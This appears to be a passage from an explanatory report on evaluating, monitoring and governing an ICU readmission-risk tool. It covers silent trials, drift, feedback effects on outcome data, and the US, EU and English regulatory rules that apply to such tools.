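The safest way to collect evidence in the hospital is a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live data and nobody treating the patients sees its estimates. It can expose faults that tests on old records miss. For instance, a research database contains the final laboratory results, while the live system at 8 a.m. may still be waiting for that morning's blood tests.

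A unit of OLVG's size would discharge about 650 patients in six months, enough to detect a badly calibrated model. If the tool's errors were as large as those of OLVG's model at Amsterdam UMC, it would predict 65 returns or deaths and about 38 would occur, a gap far too large to be chance. Six months of data would give a much less precise estimate of sensitivity. At a base rate of 7%, about 45 patients would return or die, and a measured sensitivity of 50% would have a margin of error of plus or minus 15 percentage points.

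The hospital can use these data to recalibrate the model. If the model ranks patients poorly, the hospital can retrain it on its own older records, as Leiden did with good results. It then needs to test the corrected model on later patients, because testing it on the patients used to correct it would overstate its performance. Subgroup checks will usually need other hospitals' data as well.

A silent trial cannot show how doctors will respond to the tool, so its first real use should be small. A few intensivists could use it for three months, only after making their own judgment and only to add caution. Someone should read the chart of every unflagged patient who returns or dies. There would be about 11 such charts in that time, even if the whole unit took part.

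The hospital should also decide in advance when to switch the tool off, and who can do so at night. Staff should switch it off at once if a data connection fails or an estimate used another patient's results. If the true rate in one group is clearly above the estimates, the hospital can stop showing estimates for that group while it investigates. If a low estimate contributed to the discharge of a patient who then died, the hospital should review every similar discharge. These rules are much harder to agree on after a year of use, when the unit has arranged its rounds around the tool and everyone has a reason to delay switching it off.

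### Drift

A model can lose accuracy when a hospital's patients or practices change, even if the software stays the same. Researchers call this drift. For example, a hospital might start doing heart surgery, or it might open an intermediate care unit, after which patients with the same measurements return to the ICU less often. Drift is not inevitable, as the Leiden model performed just as well when trained without its most recent data.

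Counting returns and deaths is the most direct way to detect drift, but it is slow. A unit with 1,300 discharges a year and a base rate of 7% should see about 23 returns or deaths in three months, though random variation will usually put the count anywhere from 14 to 32. If the true risk rose by half while the predicted risk stayed the same, the unit should expect about 34. A single quarterly check would then have only about a 60% chance of finding more than 32.

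Changes in the model's inputs show up sooner. The hospital can check every day whether average urea has jumped or whether the share of patients without a recent blood test has doubled. It can also count flags. With 108 discharges a month and 22% flagged, most months will have between 15 and 32 flags, so the hospital should investigate a month with 40. The cause may be harmless, such as a run of very sick patients whom the model has rated correctly.

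Jia and colleagues add that feedback from daily use should test the assumptions made before deployment. They argue that this matters more for machine learning than for ordinary software because people cannot easily inspect what a model has learned. In the OLVG illustration, the hospital would need to count how often doctors enter their own estimate before seeing the model's.

### When a prevented readmission looks like an error

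Monitoring becomes harder once staff act on the flags, because the recorded outcomes then depend on both the model and the care. A flagged patient who gets extra care and is not readmitted looks the same in the data as a false positive.

In the made-up unit, the tool flags 221 of 1,000 patients, 35 of whom would return or die if nobody acted. Suppose the staff's response is very effective and prevents 18 of these events. The records would then show 17 returns or deaths among the flagged patients and 35 among the others.

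| Measure | Nobody acts on the flags | Staff prevent 18 returns or deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who return or die | 35 | 17 |
| Unflagged patients who return or die | 35 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 8% |
| Measured sensitivity | 50% | 33% |

A manager who saw only these measures would conclude that the tool had become much worse in the year it prevented 18 returns or deaths.

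Retraining on the same records can then cause harm. Patients like the flagged ones now return or die at a rate of 8% because they receive extra care, so the new model gives them an average estimate of about 8%, below the threshold of 10%. Staff stop giving many of them extra care, and their risk goes back up to 16%. A further round of retraining would raise the estimates again.

The size of this problem depends on how well the response works. If it prevents only one in ten of the returns and deaths, the positive predictive value falls from 16% to 14%, a drop too small to notice. Readmission tools have not yet been shown to do much good, so few of them are likely to have distorted their own data badly. The problem will grow as hospitals find better responses.

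Feedback can also make a tool seem more accurate than it is. Nurses who watch flagged patients more closely may send them back to intensive care for milder problems, as may have happened in the Romanian hospital. Those returns count as correct flags, even though some of the patients would have recovered on the ward.

### Keeping the data honest

The simplest remedy is to record what staff did. For each patient, the software could store the doctor's plan from before they saw the estimate, the final decision and any extra care. Developers could then include the extra care when they retrain the model, and use it to estimate the risk without that care. But the records alone cannot fully separate the effect of the care from the effect of the illness that prompted it.

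The hospital should also keep the data from its silent trial, because they are the last records of readmissions and deaths that the tool could not have influenced. The data remain useful until patients or practices change too much.

A stronger remedy is for the software to calculate and store every patient's estimate but hide it for a random group, say one patient in ten. Outcomes in this group show how accurate the model is when nobody acts on its estimates, and comparing them with the other patients' outcomes shows whether the tool helps.

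Hiding estimates creates an ethical problem. A patient with a hidden estimate of 30% could die on the ward, and the family could then learn that the hospital's computer had the figure. In a unit with 1,300 discharges a year, 130 patients would have hidden estimates, and about nine of them would return or die. If showing the flags prevents one in ten of the returns and deaths among flagged patients, hiding them would lead to about one extra return or death every two years. If it prevents half, hiding them would lead to more than two a year.

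Nine events a year are also too few to learn much from. Thirty similar hospitals together would have about 270, enough to measure sensitivity to within 6 percentage points. Withholding estimates therefore makes sense only as a joint project approved by an ethics committee.

Withholding some estimates from doctors is defensible for now, because no trial has shown that patients do better when doctors see them. Hospitals should stop once the benefit is clear. They could also always show the highest estimates and withhold only those near the threshold, where the right decision is least certain. They would then learn nothing new about the patients at highest risk, but would avoid the cases that are hardest to defend.

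### United States: is the tool a medical device?

American law treats a readmission tool very differently depending on whether it is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, but a 2016 law excludes decision-support software that meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document reissued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets them. The guidance is not binding. To fall outside the definition of a device, the software must:

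- not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from equipment that measures the body
- work with medical information of the kind found in a patient's record
- support a health professional's decision without directing it
- let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software

The ban on analysing patterns is the hardest condition for an ICU tool to meet. The FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern, and it lists software that looks for deterioration in hourly pulse oximeter and heart rate readings as an example of a device. A tool like Pacmed Critical, which summarises the previous 24 hours of measurements, would probably count as a device too. SWIFT would probably meet this condition, because each of its five inputs is a single value.

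Strictly, software that gives one specific output, such as a single percentage, does not meet the third criterion. But at a public briefing in March, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for a single risk score if one score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The official added that use in intensive care does not by itself make a score a device.

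The fourth criterion is harder to judge. The FDA assumes that a professional making an urgent decision has no time to review the software's reasoning, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. Most ICU discharges allow a few hours for review. But the FDA also lists any software that predicts heart failure hospitalisation from daily readings as a device, and considers that use time-critical. A tool that predicts ICU readmission within 48 hours is not obviously different, so its developer would be wise to ask the agency.

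Developers need FDA permission to sell most devices that carry real risk. If the tool is not a device, the FDA does not check whether it works. The crudest tools can therefore get the least oversight, since a points score with few inputs is less likely to be regulated than a more accurate model that uses a day of monitoring data.

For software that isn't regulated as a medical device, the FDA recommends a plain description of the training data and validation, including any groups in which performance is untested or varies a lot. It also recommends telling the doctor which of a patient's inputs are missing. A hospital should ask any supplier for both.

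### United States: transparency and discrimination

Other federal rules cover predictive tools in electronic health records. Since January 2025, developers of certified record software that offers a tool such as a readmission score have had to give users 31 facts about it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who paid for the tool, what data was used to train it, how well it performs and its known risks. Developers also had to manage those risks. These requirements applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, so they did not cover a model that a hospital had built for itself.

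These requirements are about to end under HTI-5, a rule that the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised in October 2026. ONC dropped 14 of its 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 it had proposed, but it still removed the list of facts, often called a model card. The whole rule is expected to save $1.55 billion in compliance costs (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). It takes effect on December 27, 60 days after publication, and a few parts follow on January 1, 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

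A hospital can still use its contract to require the supplier to provide the 31 facts. A large hospital group will probably get them, while a small rural hospital, which has fewer staff to test the tool, may have to accept what the supplier offers.

A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to the hospital rather than the developer. The American College of Radiology reports that it prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support decisions about patient care. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify such tools. They must also take steps to reduce any discrimination, as The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* notes. The definition of these tools includes paper flowcharts, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination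 Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, so the rule covers a SWIFT score added up by hand as well as a neural network.

For a readmission tool, a hospital should find out whether the model uses age, sex or ethnicity, check its calibration and miss rates by group, and record what it did about any gap. A federal court has since struck down the parts of the 2024 rule on gender identity. HHS (2026), the health department, announced in June that the core protections remain in effect, so the duty on decision tools seems to stand. Enforcement is less certain. Before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology wrote that reorganisation and changing priorities had made it unclear how strictly the department would enforce the duty.

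### European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device of at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk classes. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, a risk that the developer of a discharge tool would have to consider. From class IIa upwards, an independent body must assess the product before it gets a CE mark. The developer must also manage risks, evaluate the clinical evidence, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. Pacmed Critical's CE mark means that it has met such requirements, but is not evidence that it has reduced readmissions.

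A hospital that builds its own model, as Leiden has, can use it without a CE mark under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market can meet its patients' needs equally well. Because Pacmed Critical is on sale, Leiden would have to explain why its own model serves its patients better.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Medical devices that contain AI remain high-risk, apart from some that developers can certify themselves, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. A readmission tool in class IIa or above would therefore be high-risk. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, and December 2, 2027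 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The 2028 date applies to a readmission tool that is a medical device.

From then on, the developer will have to document the training data, keep automatic logs and design the tool so that people can oversee it. The hospital will have to follow the instructions for use, monitor the tool's performance and assign trained staff to oversee it. Some of these duties overlap with medical-device law. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the European Commission will be able to limit the AI Act's application where a product's own law has similar requirements, so the final list may be shorter.

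The same change could help with subgroup checks because it allows developers and hospitals to process personal data when strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias, subject to strict safeguards. For example, a Dutch hospital that wanted to test calibration by ethnicity would have a clearer legal basis for using the data.

### England

The National Health Service in England comes closest to requiring a safety case for each hospital. Its clinical safety standards for health software are DCB0129, for developers, and DCB0160, for organisations that use it. Both have been under review, so a hospital should check for newer versions. Each standard requires a hazard log, a clinical safety case report and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health professional with training in risk management. Software that is a medical device must also comply with British device law.

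For a readmission tool, the developer's report would cover hazards such as a missing dialysis record or an estimate for the wrong patient. The hospital would then write its own report about how its doctors use the estimate and what happens on its wards. It cannot rely on the developer's report alone, because the developer does not know, for example, how many of the hospital's nurses are on duty the night after a discharge.
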